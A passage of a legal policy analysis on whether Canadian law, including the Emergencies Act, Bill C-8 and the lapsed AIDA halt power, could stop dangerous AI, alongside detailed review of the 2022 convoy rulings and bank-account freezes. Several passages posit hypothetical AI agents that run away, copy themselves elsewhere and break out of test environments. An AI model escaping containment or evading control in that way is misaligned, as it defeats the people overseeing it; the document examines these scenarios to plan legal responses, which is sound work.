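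The law offers less help before any harm has occurred. Courts can grant an injunction to prevent harm, but they generally want strong evidence that it is about to happen. Training a risky model is not a crime in itself, and it is not obvious whose legal rights the developer would violate.

### The new telecommunications and cybersecurity powers

The most important recent change is Bill C-8, which received royal assent on 15 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-8* (2026). It lets the federal government issue security orders to telecommunications companies. Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Strengthens Cyber Security and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) confirms that this part of the law took effect immediately.

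Cabinet can now forbid a telecommunications company from using a named supplier's products or services, or order it to remove them from its network. Mondaq's *Canada’s Bill C-8* explains that the minister of industry has a longer list of powers, ending with a general power to direct a company to do, or not do, a specified thing. Mondaq's *Canada’s New Cybersecurity Framework* adds that the minister can regulate the telecommunications service that companies provide to particular people.

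Together these powers might let the minister order an internet provider to disconnect a data centre from which AI agents were attacking other computers. The agents could keep running, but they could no longer reach their victims through that connection. The minister would not need a declaration of emergency, a vote in Parliament or a judge's prior approval. A House of Commons committee had voted to require prior judicial authorisation, but the Speaker ruled the amendment out of order in March 2026. Mondaq's *Bill C‑8 Passes House Of Commons Following Substantive Amendments And Speaker’s Ruling* reports that this left only judicial review after the order.

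The government can make an order only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the order is necessary to secure the Canadian telecommunications system against threats. Agents attacking the network itself would clearly meet this test. A foreign chatbot that gave terrorists instructions for making a virus might not, even though it would be very dangerous, because it could do so without disrupting the network. The version of the bill that the House passed also excludes the effects of lawful expression and persuasion from what it counts as interference with the system.

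The minister can also give these orders only to telecommunications companies, so the powers could not be used to tell an AI developer to cancel a training run.

Bill C-8 also created the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, which covers designated companies in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport, but not hospitals or municipal water systems. According to the Government of Canada's summary of the legislation, those companies will have to follow cybersecurity directions. Most of this part of the bill still needs cabinet orders to bring it into force. Even then, it would mainly help potential victims. The government might direct a pipeline company to disconnect an AI tool from its pipeline controls, but the tool's developer could keep offering it to everyone else.

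### Privacy, exports and foreign investment

Privacy law has already produced something close to an AI halt order. In December 2021 the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop offering its service in those provinces and to stop collecting images of people there without consent. The orders show that provinces can act against a foreign AI company. But they came almost two years after the regulators began investigating, and they depended on Clearview's use of personal information, which an AI agent attacking a power station may not use.

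The federal privacy commissioner has weaker powers and cannot issue binding orders or fines, according to CityNews' *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, would give both powers to a new regulator. CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $25 million or 5% of global revenue. Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use* notes that the bill concerns personal data and does not mention artificial intelligence by name. Officials expect setting up the regulator to take at least 18 months.

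Export controls could stop a developer from sending certain chips or technology abroad without a permit, but they would not stop a model from running in Toronto.

The Investment Canada Act gives cabinet more power, but only over foreign investors. After a national security review, cabinet can block a purchase, impose conditions or order a foreign company to give up its Canadian business. In November 2024 the government ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian operations, but Canadians could still use the app. A similar order against a foreign AI company could close its Toronto office while leaving its service online.

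### The bill on AI chatbots

Bill C-34 is the bill before Parliament that deals most directly with AI. It would require social media companies to keep children under 16 off their platforms unless they qualify for an exemption, and would regulate AI chatbots. Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. The committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The Senate would have to consider the bill after the House.

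Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful behaviour, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). A new regulator could hold hearings, compel evidence and impose fines of up to 5% of global revenue, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*. It could also issue binding orders, conceivably including one to withdraw a dangerous feature, but the bill aims to protect users, especially children, from what chatbots tell them.

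The definition of a chatbot would exclude many AI systems that could cause a national emergency. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* lists five conditions that a system must meet, including being open to the public in Canada and being capable of simulating a lasting human-like relationship. ChatGPT may well meet all five, but an unreleased model in training would not, nor would agents that a company used only internally, like those in the runaway-agents case.

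The following table applies existing law to the four cases.

| AI case | Ordinary law to try first | Where it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway agents | An injunction or search warrant, or a telecommunications order to disconnect the data centre | The agents have already copied themselves to computers elsewhere |
| Deliberate attack | Arrests and the seizure of equipment | Nobody knows who the attackers are, or they are abroad |
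| Foreseen danger | An injunction to prevent harm | The developer has broken no law and the danger is uncertain |
| Foreign service | A court order or telecommunications order to block it | The service does not threaten the network, or users evade the block |

Ordinary law offers the government least against a foreseen danger, so the last-resort requirement would be easiest to meet in that case. However, the Act's other requirements are also hardest to meet when the danger is only foreseen.

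### The halt power that Parliament did not pass

Canada came fairly close to having an AI halt power in ordinary law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, four months after the convoy. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ends the session and all unfinished government bills.

Section 17 of AIDA would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to stop using it or making it available. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use created "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister could then have filed the order with the Federal Court, making it enforceable like an order of that court. The power would not have depended on a declaration of emergency or on anyone's political motive.

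This would have worked well against runaway agents if the regulations classed the system as high-impact. It would have been less useful against a foreseen danger. A developer that is still training a model is arguably neither using it nor making it available, and harm that might follow months later is hard to call imminent. A statute for that case would need to cover training expressly and allow an order based on serious but uncertain risk.

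### Why a good AI law would narrow access to the Emergencies Act

If AIDA's halt power were in force, cabinet would find it much harder to declare an emergency over a system that a minister could order out of use. The Emergencies Act is a last resort, so better ordinary law on any subject reduces how often the government may use it. Bill C-8 has probably already made the Act harder to use for attacks on telecommunications, because cabinet would now have to explain why a disconnection order was not enough.

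That should not discourage Parliament from passing an AI law. A minister using such a law could act against one company without first establishing a national emergency, and the developer would know the rules beforehand. The government would also not have to fit a software failure into language written for chemical spills and terrorism.

Cabinet might still be able to declare an emergency if the existing law were weak. If a regulator had to give a developer 30 days' notice before making an order, cabinet could reasonably say that the law would not deal with fast-moving agents in time. A declaration would be harder to justify if the law were good but a developer ignored it. The convoy ruling suggests that cabinet should then try to enforce the law, with more police or a court order, before declaring an emergency.

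Whether the requirement is met depends on what the law can do at the time, regardless of why Parliament left a gap. A government that had failed for years to pass an AI statute could therefore rely on the lack of one. If it did so repeatedly, judges might become suspicious, because the Federal Court of Appeal has insisted that the Act is for exceptional circumstances.

### Whether a lasting AI danger can be temporary

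A national emergency must also be "of a temporary nature". Nobody needed to argue about this in 2022, because a blockade ends when the trucks leave. An AI danger could last much longer. If someone published a model that could help people make a deadly virus, anyone could keep a copy, and the danger would not end after 90 days.

Section 3 uses the word "temporary" to describe the situation, so the Act does not require the government to remove the underlying risk forever. An earthquake can be a temporary emergency even though the fault beneath the city is permanent. Similarly, a wave of attacks by runaway agents could be temporary even if other companies kept building similar agents.

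An emergency measure can last longer than a few weeks and still be temporary. In the 1976 *Anti-Inflation Reference*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld federal wage and price controls as emergency legislation, although Parliament had designed them to last about three years. That case concerned a statute, not cabinet orders, but the appeal judges noted that the Emergencies Act's definition of a national emergency closely follows the language of the case's opinions. Cabinet can also renew a declaration.

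A permanent ban on training powerful models would be harder to justify under the Act than a temporary halt. If cabinet kept renewing an emergency because AI remained dangerous in general, it would be using temporary powers to run a permanent system of regulation. Each renewal would strengthen the constitutional concern that led the court to read section 3 narrowly, because the normal division of powers would stay suspended.

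The government would have a better chance of defending an order against the foreseen danger if it could explain what would change while the order lasted. For example, independent experts might need six weeks to test whether a developer had repaired its security, or Parliament might already be debating a bill to regulate the training run. If the government could say only that the model would be as dangerous next year as it is today, a court could reasonably conclude that the situation was not temporary.

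## The evidence cabinet needs, and why the inquiry and the courts disagreed

Before declaring an emergency, cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that one exists, but it does not have to prove it. Justice Rouleau's inquiry, the Federal Court and the Federal Court of Appeal all applied that standard to the same events of 2022. Rouleau thought, with some hesitation, that cabinet had reasonable grounds, but all four judges who heard the court cases thought it did not. Their reasons matter most for an AI danger that has been foreseen but has not yet caused damage, because cabinet would have to rely on test results and predictions.

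### What "reasonable grounds" means

According to ACLRC, Richard Mosley held in his 2024 ruling that the standard requires more than suspicion but less than proof on a balance of probabilities (showing that something is more likely than not). A minister's belief also needs an objective basis in "compelling and credible information", so sincere fear is not enough.

Mosley also called this a standard of probability rather than possibility. Although people do not usually call something probable if its chance is below 50%, the word fits this lower standard if it means a real likelihood supported by good evidence, with no fixed percentage. For example, an anonymous tip that somebody might attack a dam would justify suspicion. If police also found explosives, a plan of the dam and messages setting a date, cabinet would have reasonable grounds to believe in the threat, even if the evidence could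 not yet convict anyone.

Parliament replaced the original bill's "of the opinion" with this standard so that courts could review the decision. Under the War Measures Act, judges had mostly declined to intervene. In 1923 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, treated the existence of an emergency as a matter of "statesmanship". Perrin Beatty told a parliamentary committee in February 1988 that the new wording would let people take the government to court if they believed it had acted "frivolously". Bud Bradley later said the change affected about 20 subsections.

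Beatty also said that courts could rule on whether the government had reasonable grounds, though the government could argue that his word "frivolously" suggests light review. Parliament kept the weaker wording elsewhere in the Act, where cabinet can delay consulting a province about a public order emergency if it is "of the opinion" that consulting first would endanger the plan. Parliament evidently chose not to leave the existence of an emergency to cabinet's opinion in the same way.

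### How judges review cabinet's decision

Canadian courts usually review official decisions for reasonableness, asking whether the decision is justified by its reasons, the facts and the law. The Supreme Court of Canada restated this method in *Vavilov* (2019), a case about an official's decision to cancel a man's citizenship certificate.

Under *Vavilov*, a judge starts with the decision-maker's reasons and does not ask what the judge would have decided. The reasoning must be coherent and rational, and the decision must be justified in light of the facts and the law that limit the decision-maker's choices. Even a flawlessly reasoned decision therefore fails review if it rests on an untenable reading of a statute.

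In the convoy case, the government gave its reasons in the section 58 explanation. The Federal Court of Appeal said the government kept emphasising that its reasoning only had to be coherent and rational. The judges called this "only one leg" of the test.

How much choice an official has depends on the statute. A law that lets a minister act "in the public interest" leaves room for more reasonable decisions than one that sets out precise legal definitions. The government argued that cabinet deserved extra deference because it is at the top of the executive and has to take precautions in an emergency. The court replied that neither fact changes how closely judges examine a decision. It also rejected Saskatchewan's request to apply the stricter correctness standard, under which judges substitute their own answer. The court said that an intervening province could not turn the case into a constitutional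 challenge that none of the parties had made.

*Vavilov* also requires fuller reasons when a decision has harsh consequences for people. The appeal judges applied this requirement to emergency powers. They asked for a particularly strong justification because a declaration also temporarily suspends the normal division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces.

### What the law leaves to cabinet

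Section 17 says cabinet "may" declare a public order emergency when it believes, on reasonable grounds, that one exists and "necessitates the taking of special temporary measures". The Federal Court of Appeal treated the existence of the emergency and the need for special measures as preconditions that judges can check objectively. Once cabinet has met them, it has broad discretion over whether to make the declaration. Judges should defer to that decision because ministers are better placed to balance competing interests and allocate public resources when events are moving quickly.

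This discretion gives a government less protection than it might seem to. Cabinet can use it only after showing that there is a national emergency and that special measures are necessary, and few governments would then decide to do nothing. Most legal disputes are therefore likely to be about the preconditions, where cabinet gets the least deference.

Rouleau saw more room for judgment in the preconditions themselves. In a passage the government relied on in court, he wrote that the Act uses "broad, open-ended concepts such as 'threat' and 'serious'", about which reasonable people can disagree. The appeal judges answered that open-ended words do not make an objective test discretionary, and that Parliament had given "threats to the security of Canada" a specific definition.

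Their answer is convincing for that phrase, but less so on whether other laws can "effectively" deal with a crisis, because Parliament did not define that word and applying it depends partly on predicting what police or protesters will do next. The court did accept that cabinet need only make a broad assessment of existing law, which leaves some room for such predictions.

### The three verdicts

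According to the Public Order Emergency Commission, Rouleau's mandate was to examine and report on the circumstances that led to the declaration and the measures the government took. His mandate did not include deciding whether the declaration was lawful. Alford (2023) noted in a newspaper article that Rouleau accepted that his view did not bind the Federal Court.

He gave one anyway. Sarnia News Today's *Commission concludes invocation of the Emergency Act was necessary* (2023) quotes his conclusion that cabinet had "reasonable grounds to believe" there was a national emergency. Spratt (2023), in *Rouleau’s Emergencies Act report has sharp words for the Ottawa Police Service*, quotes his finding that there was "credible and compelling evidence" for that belief. The courts later used almost exactly the same words, so Rouleau does not seem to have applied a lower standard of evidence.

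Rouleau reached his conclusion "with reluctance", as quoted in The Western Producer's *Commission justifies emergency order, citing ‘potential for violence’* (2023). He also wrote that he did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming" and that there was "significant strength" in the opposing arguments, as quoted in *Justice Centre Disappointed with Commissioner Rouleau’s Conclusion that Invocation of Emergencies Act*, a statement by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group that opposed the declaration.

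Mosley ruled against the government, but he wrote at the end of his reasons that he had initially leaned towards finding the decision reasonable. He had considerable sympathy for the ministers and wrote, "Had I been at their tables at that time, I may have agreed". He acknowledged that the arguments of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation had influenced his thinking.

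He said that courts should defer to cabinet and not reweigh its evidence. But he held that cabinet was owed no special deference on the legal thresholds, because the definition of a security threat had only one reasonable interpretation. He found that the evidence did not meet that definition, although he thought a definition designed to restrain an intelligence agency might be poorly suited to emergency powers.

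The appeal judges reviewed cabinet's decision without deferring to Mosley. They agreed with him but put more weight on the gaps in cabinet's reasons. They noted how often the section 58 explanation said that something "could" or "may" happen. They also called it a "critical factor" that cabinet had acted before officials completed a second threat assessment.

| | Commission (2023) | Federal Court (2024) | Federal Court of Appeal (2026) |
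|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a security threat | Credible and compelling, though not overwhelming | Too weak: the one clear threat was at Coutts, where police had dealt with it | Too weak: apart from Coutts, mostly vague or speculative |
| Whether ordinary powers could cope | Cabinet could reasonably believe they could not | They could, except perhaps in Ottawa | They could, though Ottawa needed more police |
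| Strength of the conclusion | Reluctant; reasonable people could disagree | Firm, after an initial leaning the other way | Unanimous; the protests fell "well short" of a national security threat |

### Why they disagreed

The inquiry and the courts disagreed little about what had happened and somewhat more about what was likely to follow. Rouleau thought the potential for violence was real, while the judges saw isolated incidents that local police could manage. Mosley also called the Proclamation's claim that the emergency existed throughout Canada an "overstatement".

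Differences over the meaning of the law explain more of the disagreement, at least on security threats. Mosley said that if Parliament had not tied "threats to the security of Canada" to the CSIS Act definition, he would have upheld cabinet's view on a deferential standard. A broader statute would therefore have changed his decision on this point, even with the same evidence.

The inquiry and the courts also differed in how much they deferred to cabinet. If reasonable people can disagree about whether a threat is serious, a close case should usually be decided in cabinet's favour, and Rouleau thought this case was close. The courts did not defer to cabinet on what the definition meant, so under their approach ministers can act unlawfully even when their mistake about the law is understandable.

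Rouleau could also consider what ministers told him months later about why they had acted, whereas the courts had to assess the reasons cabinet gave at the time. This difference probably mattered most for the national emergency test, where the government failed to explain in writing why the police and existing laws were inadequate. Better reasons in February 2022 might have reduced the disagreement on that test, but they would not have supplied the missing evidence of serious violence.

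### The memorandum and the secret legal opinion

A court reviewing a decision normally sees only the material the decision-maker had. When the constitution foundation asked for that material, the government at first listed six documents: the Proclamation, the Regulations, the Economic Order and the order in council for each. It withheld the submissions to the Governor in Council under a law that keeps cabinet deliberations secret. It later released redacted minutes of the ministers' crisis meetings and of the cabinet meeting on 13 February.

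The Commission brought out much more, and the two civil liberties groups asked to add some of its documents and testimony to the court record. Mosley allowed almost all of it, either as background or to show that cabinet had no evidence on a particular point. The appeal court agreed. Without cabinet's papers, the judges would have had little to review except the orders themselves, the explanation to Parliament and certificates keeping everything else secret.

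The most important addition was the memorandum in which Janice Charette, the acting Clerk of the Privy Council and head of the public service, recommended using the Act. She told the inquiry it was the "culmination" of the public service's advice. In it, she told Prime Minister Justin Trudeau that a more detailed threat assessment was coming separately, but she testified that no such written assessment existed. The court could properly count this against the government because Trudeau did not have the assessment when he made his decision.

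The government never released the legal opinion on whether the situation met the Act's threshold, claiming privilege. Mosley drew no adverse inference from the privilege claims. That seems fair, since governments, like everyone else, need confidential legal advice. But the unreleased opinion could not help the government either, so judges had to use the explanation to Parliament and the memorandum to work out how cabinet understood the law.

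The government also hurt its case by redacting the minutes that might have shown ministers discussing why soldiers were unsuitable for removing the convoy. The judges refused to assume that this discussion had taken place.

Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary whose author assisted the constitution foundation's lawyers, takes the ruling to suggest that officials may sometimes have a duty to seek more information, or that courts may at least hold it against them if they could have sought it but did not. The Federal Court of Appeal did not state this as a general rule, but a future cabinet would be unwise not to ask obvious questions.

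### The government's complaint about hindsight

The government argues that the judges did cabinet's job with advantages cabinet never had. The Attorney General of Canada (2024) argued in writing to the appeal court that Mosley had acted like a "first-instance decision maker", using hindsight and an expanded record to make his own findings. *Vavilov* requires judges to begin with the decision-maker's reasons, but government lawyers pointed out at the hearing that Mosley had written ten paragraphs of his own analysis of the national emergency before mentioning the section 58 explanation.

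Mosley's own words support the complaint: he acknowledged revisiting the decision "with the benefit of hindsight" and with more facts and law than cabinet had. The government also objected that he treated the blockades as isolated incidents that had ended without violence, when ministers could not have known on 14 February how they would all end.

If cabinet acts early and prevents a disaster, the emergency can look imaginary in hindsight. If judges took the lack of a disaster as evidence that there was no emergency, ministers would have a reason to wait until people were hurt. Global News quotes the government's warning to the Supreme Court that the lower courts' approach "hamstrings governments' ability to respond effectively to future crises".

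The appeal judges answered that they were reviewing cabinet's decision, not Mosley's, and had to judge it on the facts and law before cabinet at the time. They found his concluding remarks curious but did not think the remarks undermined his whole analysis. They said that even if he would have made the same choice as the ministers, that would not make it reasonable, because a judge in government could also make mistakes.

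They also agreed with the government that a court should ask whether cabinet reasonably found grounds to believe there was a threat, not whether there really was one. But they said cabinet cannot reasonably believe there was a threat on evidence too weak to meet the legal standard.

The complaint that the courts judged cabinet in hindsight is fairly strong against parts of Mosley's reasons and weaker against the appeal ruling. The appeal judges relied on a police report that probably came too late for ministers to see. But most of their main points concerned things cabinet knew or could have found out before invoking the Act: CSIS had not found a threat, most provinces had said they did not need the Act, and the promised threat assessment did not exist.

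The government may have another good argument about the burden of proof. Under *Vavilov*, the person challenging a decision must show that it is unreasonable. The appeal court instead wrote that "it is for the decision-maker to establish the reasonableness of its decision". The Supreme Court might correct this, but the result may not change, since a challenger can also point to evidence and explanations missing from the file.

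### Evidence of a danger and evidence of an emergency

To stop a training run before any harm occurred, cabinet would probably have to declare a public welfare emergency and argue that an accident was imminent. The reasonable-grounds standard applies to that kind of emergency too.

Suppose testers run a new AI model 100 times in a sealed computer environment, and it breaks out 30 times. That would be compelling evidence that the model can escape that environment. Cabinet would need separate evidence that the model could get past the developer's real security, which might be stronger, and that it would hurt people if it did.

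How sure cabinet must be is also separate from how large the risk must be. If several excellent studies all put the chance of a disaster at 2%, cabinet has very good grounds to believe there is a 2% chance. Whether a 2% chance is an emergency depends on other words in the Act, such as "imminent" and "seriously endangers", and not on the reasonable-grounds standard.

The government could argue that a danger can exist before any harm occurs. A leaking gas main endangers a street before anyone lights a match, and inspectors can measure the leak. The AI equivalent might be a known security flaw at a developer, together with tests showing that the model can find and exploit it. A general forecast that advanced AI might escape human control is more like knowing that old gas mains sometimes leak. It is a good reason for inspections, but it does not show that there is a danger today.

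The convoy ruling suggests that judges would want something like the measured leak. They objected that the government's predictions had few details to support them. They did not object to predictions as such, and the Act covers imminent accidents, but a file on a foreseen AI danger would need to be specific.

| What cabinet has to show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The system could cause serious harm | Tests of that system, with complete logs, repeated by people outside the company |
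| An accident is about to happen | The start date of the run, earlier escapes and security flaws that the developer has not fixed |
| Canadians' lives, health or safety are in serious danger | An account of which services the system could disable and how this would hurt people |
| Provinces and existing laws cannot cope | Advice from the provinces, police and regulators, with cabinet's answer to any objections |
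| Special measures are necessary | An explanation of how a halt would reduce the danger and what would happen during it |

### Who could supply the evidence

The developer would have most of the evidence, since it knows the training plan, holds the test logs and employs the people who understand the system best. But no AI statute requires a developer to hand this material over. Police normally couldn't get a search warrant for it either, because they need reasonable grounds to believe there has been an offence, and a lawful training run would not provide those grounds.

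An employee could warn the government. The Criminal Code makes it an offence for an employer to punish employees who report crimes to the authorities, but this offence may not protect an employee who reports a lawful training run. Cabinet would also have to check whether the employee had seen the test results or had only heard about them.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI, would be the natural body to test the system. It can examine models that anyone can download or use, but it has no statutory power to demand access to unreleased ones, so it would generally need the developer's cooperation. A developer might give it everything it needed if they had already agreed to outside testing, but would have an obvious reason to refuse if it was hiding a problem.

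The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has relevant technical skills. But its statute bars it from directing its own intelligence or cybersecurity activities at Canadians or at anyone in Canada, so it could not break into a Toronto developer's computers on its own authority. It can assist police or CSIS acting under their own legal powers, and it can help protect some important private systems at the owner's request with ministerial authorisation. It could also collect foreign intelligence about a dangerous project abroad.

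CSIS could help if a foreign state was trying to steal the model or somebody was planning to use it for sabotage. But its main power to investigate probably does not cover a developer who is merely reckless, so CSIS might not report on the danger, and cabinet should not treat its silence as evidence either way.

Cabinet cannot easily use the Emergencies Act to get the evidence it needs to declare an emergency, because the Act's special powers are available only after the declaration. A developer's refusal to share its test results might justify suspicion, but it would not be compelling evidence that an AI's escape was imminent. Cabinet should still ask for the results and record the answer, so that a court could see that ministers had tried to get the missing evidence.

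### When experts disagree

Experts would probably disagree about a foreseen AI danger. The institute might warn of an escape while the developer's scientists called the test unrealistic and outside researchers were divided. This disagreement would not prevent cabinet from acting, because the standard is lower than proof on a balance of probabilities and judges are not supposed to reweigh the evidence.

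Cabinet would have to explain why it preferred one view over another, which it failed to do in 2022 when most provinces opposed using the Act. A memorandum on AI should set out the developer's best objections and answer them. For example, if the developer said that its real security was much better than the security in the test environment, cabinet would need evidence of that.

Cabinet should give more weight to what experts have examined than to how many are on each side. Three engineers who had tested the model and read its logs could give cabinet better grounds for declaring an emergency than 300 researchers who had signed a general warning. Likewise, a famous scientist's assurance that AI cannot escape should carry little weight if there is a record of this system escaping.

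A public body's expertise could also count against the government. Judges would probably expect cabinet to give substantial weight to the AI institute's findings about a model, as the appeal court did with CSIS's assessment of the convoy. If the institute had tested the model and considered an escape unlikely, cabinet could still disagree, but it would need a specific reason, such as a flaw the developer discovered after the test.

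Honest experts will write that a model "could" escape, because they cannot be certain. Officials should keep such words even if the file would look stronger without them, and should state what the experts observed, how often it happened and what would still have to go wrong for the model to escape.

The less time cabinet had, the less complete its file would need to be. If AI agents were already shutting down hospitals, judges would have to allow for ministers having decided within hours on partial information. If a training run was due to start in three weeks, cabinet would have time to ask for a second test and would struggle to justify acting before the results arrived.

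## How the 2022 orders made banks freeze accounts

Once cabinet has declared a public order emergency, it can make orders that bind private companies as well as protesters. In February 2022 the Economic Order made financial firms decide for themselves which customers were taking part in the blockades and freeze their accounts without a court order. The Federal Court of Appeal later held that the reporting under the order breached the Charter but the freezing did not.

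The Economic Order is also the closest precedent for using private firms to stop an AI system.

### Who was a designated person

People became designated persons under the Economic Order by doing something the Regulations banned, and stopped being designated when they stopped doing it. The Order did not list them by name.

The orders banned much more than blocking roads with trucks. Besides the bans on assemblies, travel and material support, *Emergencies Act Measures*, Department of Justice Canada's clause-by-clause explanation of the orders, lists two others. One was on causing a child to take part in a banned assembly or come within 500 metres of one, and the other was on some foreign nationals entering Canada to join or help one.

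The ban on giving property covered donors. Isabelle Jacques, an assistant deputy minister of finance, told a parliamentary hearing that the Economic Order was not retroactive (Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency, *Evidence*, 2022). A $50 gift on 10 February therefore did not make someone a designated person, but the same gift on 16 February probably did. The RCMP said that it never gave financial firms a list of donors, so the danger to small donors may have been mostly theoretical. Still, the order's wording covered them, and firms had to apply it even to customers the police had not mentioned.

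### What financial firms had to do

The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) imposed four main duties on almost every kind of business that handles other people's money, including banks, trust companies, investment dealers, cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies.

1. Check. Firms had to determine "on a continuing basis" whether they held property that belonged to a designated person or that somebody else controlled on that person's behalf. The Department of Justice expected these checks to identify people who had left the protests as well as people who had joined them.

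2. Freeze. Firms had to stop dealing in a designated person's property "wherever situated", stop making money available to that person and stop providing financial services. Existing insurance policies stayed in force, except policies on vehicles that people were using in a banned assembly.

3. Register and report. Crowdfunding platforms and payment companies that held a designated person's property had to register with FINTRAC, the federal agency that collects financial intelligence on money laundering and terrorist financing. They also had to report suspicious transactions and transactions of $10,000 or more. The appeal court's summary implies that every covered firm had to register, but the text of the Economic Order limits this duty to crowdfunding and payment companies.

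4. Disclose. Every covered firm had to tell the RCMP or CSIS "without delay" about any property that it had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person. It also had to hand over any information it had about transactions involving that property.

The Economic Order also let federal, provincial and territorial government institutions, including police, give firms information that would help them apply the order.

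Nobody could sue a firm for complying with the order. The Department of Justice described this as protection for firms that acted in good faith, but the clause protects a firm only "for complying with this Order". A bank that froze the account of someone who had never been near a blockade was arguably not complying with the order, so that customer might still have had a claim.

It is less clear what would have happened to a bank that refused to freeze an account. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Scoping the Measures made under the Emergencies Act* (2022), breaching the Regulations was a crime but breaching the Economic Order was not. The Economic Order contains no penalty, but the appeal court wrote that the Emergencies Act itself creates offences for contravening any order made under section 19. Most banks would probably have complied either way, because they depend on government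 licences and had little to gain from defending a few customers.

### Where cabinet found the power

Section 19(1) of the Emergencies Act lists the subjects on which cabinet can make orders during a public order emergency. The list consists of public assemblies, travel, "the use of specified property", protected places, public utilities, "essential services" and penalties, and does not include bank accounts.

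The Proclamation connected the bank measures to the powers over property and services. It said cabinet might direct people "to render essential services to relieve the impacts of the blockade". Among those services it listed stopping the use of property to fund the blockade, reporting transactions to FINTRAC and checking whether customers were taking part. The Economic Order then described its contents as "measures with respect to property".

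The property power seems the better legal basis, because money in an account is property and stopping its owner from spending it regulates its use. But the word "specified" fits the Economic Order poorly. The order identified people by their conduct and then covered everything they owned, so it froze the money a protester needed for rent as well as the money for diesel.

The essential services power fits less well, because a bank that cuts off a customer is withholding a service. Reviewing accounts and reporting to the police could be called a service to the government, but section 19(1) provides for reasonable compensation when cabinet orders people to provide essential services. The Regulations offered compensation to tow-truck operators, while the Economic Order offered none to the banks.

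In its Charter analysis, the appeal court named the part of section 19(1) that deals with penalties as the authority for the Economic Order, but did not explain how a power over property or services extends to freezing accounts. A future government therefore could not rely on the ruling as approval of this use of section 19.

### How many accounts firms froze

According to the Federal Court of Appeal, the RCMP gave financial firms information about roughly 57 people and entities, which led the firms to freeze about 257 accounts. That is an average of between four and five accounts per name, as expected when a freeze covers everything a customer has with a bank.

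Jacques gave a higher figure. The financial industry had told her department that it froze about 280 financial products, worth about $8 million in total. One payment company held $3.8 million of this.

The two counts probably differ because they cover different sets of freezes. Jacques's figure covered credit cards and lines of credit as well as savings and chequing accounts. It also came from the industry, so it should include freezes that firms decided on themselves, while the court's figure covers freezes that resulted from RCMP information. Neither the court nor the department compared the two counts, so this explanation is an inference.

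FINTRAC had a smaller role than the announcements suggested. On the day of the Proclamation, Finance Minister Chrystia Freeland said that crowdfunding platforms and their payment companies had to register with the agency "as of today", according to The Logic's *Feds announced crackdown on blockade financing without the measures*. Registration normally takes about 30 days, and the emergency ended before FINTRAC had formally registered any company under the Economic Order. The agency had no power to freeze accounts, and one of its officials told MPs that nobody had told it which accounts the firms were freezing, as quoted on openparliament.ca.

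### One account, from the police file to its release

Denis Beaudoin, the RCMP official in charge of sharing information with financial firms, said in an affidavit that the force mainly passed on details of people whom the Ottawa or Ontario police were already investigating and people whom officers had identified from their trucks, such as those parked on Wellington Street in front of Parliament. He added that nobody contacted the suspects before the RCMP shared their details.

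The RCMP sends a man's name to his bank, which must decide for itself whether he is a designated person. If so, it freezes his chequing account, credit card and line of credit. It must also tell the RCMP or CSIS that the accounts exist and what it knows about the transactions. The man may first learn of the freeze when his card is declined.

On 19 February he drives home. He is no longer taking part in a banned assembly, so under the Economic Order his bank must start serving him again. But the bank doesn't know he has left, and he has no official way to prove it. Jacques said firms began unfreezing accounts on 21 February, after the RCMP sent them updated information, and had released every account by 24 February. The man might therefore have spent several days without access to his accounts after doing what the government wanted.

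### Mistakes, joint accounts and getting off the list

The Economic Order did not explain how to identify a designated person, so firms that did not have a name from the police asked the RCMP how to do so. According to RCMP meeting notes that the appeal court quoted, the force said it could try to supply the names of people whom police had arrested. It also told firms to "leverage the news" and use public information from the internet and social media.

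A news photograph is a poor basis for freezing an account. It might show that someone with a common name was in Ottawa, but not whether that person was blocking a street or on the way to work. Most freezes appear to have had a better basis. Jacques said they mostly followed from RCMP information, but that some firms froze accounts after noticing suspicious transactions and making their own checks.

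Government officials told reporters that people with no connection to the protests should contact their bank, which would take further steps to confirm their identity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Banks in awkward position to enforce Emergencies Act*. That might have helped someone the bank had confused with a protester of the same name. It would have been less useful to someone who had been on Parliament Hill with a placard and disputed that this was illegal, because the bank had no authority to settle a legal dispute.

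The freezes also affected people who had not protested. The Canadian Bankers Association told MPs that a freeze on a joint account normally covers the whole account, so a protester's wife could have lost access to grocery money. The association asked the Department of Finance about humanitarian exceptions, but the government revoked the Economic Order before deciding, according to openparliament.ca.

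The government later argued in court that exempting joint account holders would have made the freezes easy to evade. It has a point, since a protester could have asked his wife to withdraw the money. But the Economic Order could have let her withdraw a modest weekly sum for food and rent, which would have done little to fund the blockades.

The Public Order Emergency Commission considered most of the emergency measures appropriate and effective. But it criticised the Economic Order for giving firms no discretion over whether to freeze an account, and for giving people no clear way to have their accounts unfrozen after they left the protests. The Commission's recommendations included reforms to the Emergencies Act, but both faults were in cabinet's own order, so a future cabinet could avoid them without waiting for Parliament to amend the Act.

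### Whether the freezes helped to end the protests

Jacques said the Economic Order aimed to cut off money for illegal activities and to discourage people from taking part. The evidence that it achieved these aims is mostly based on timing.

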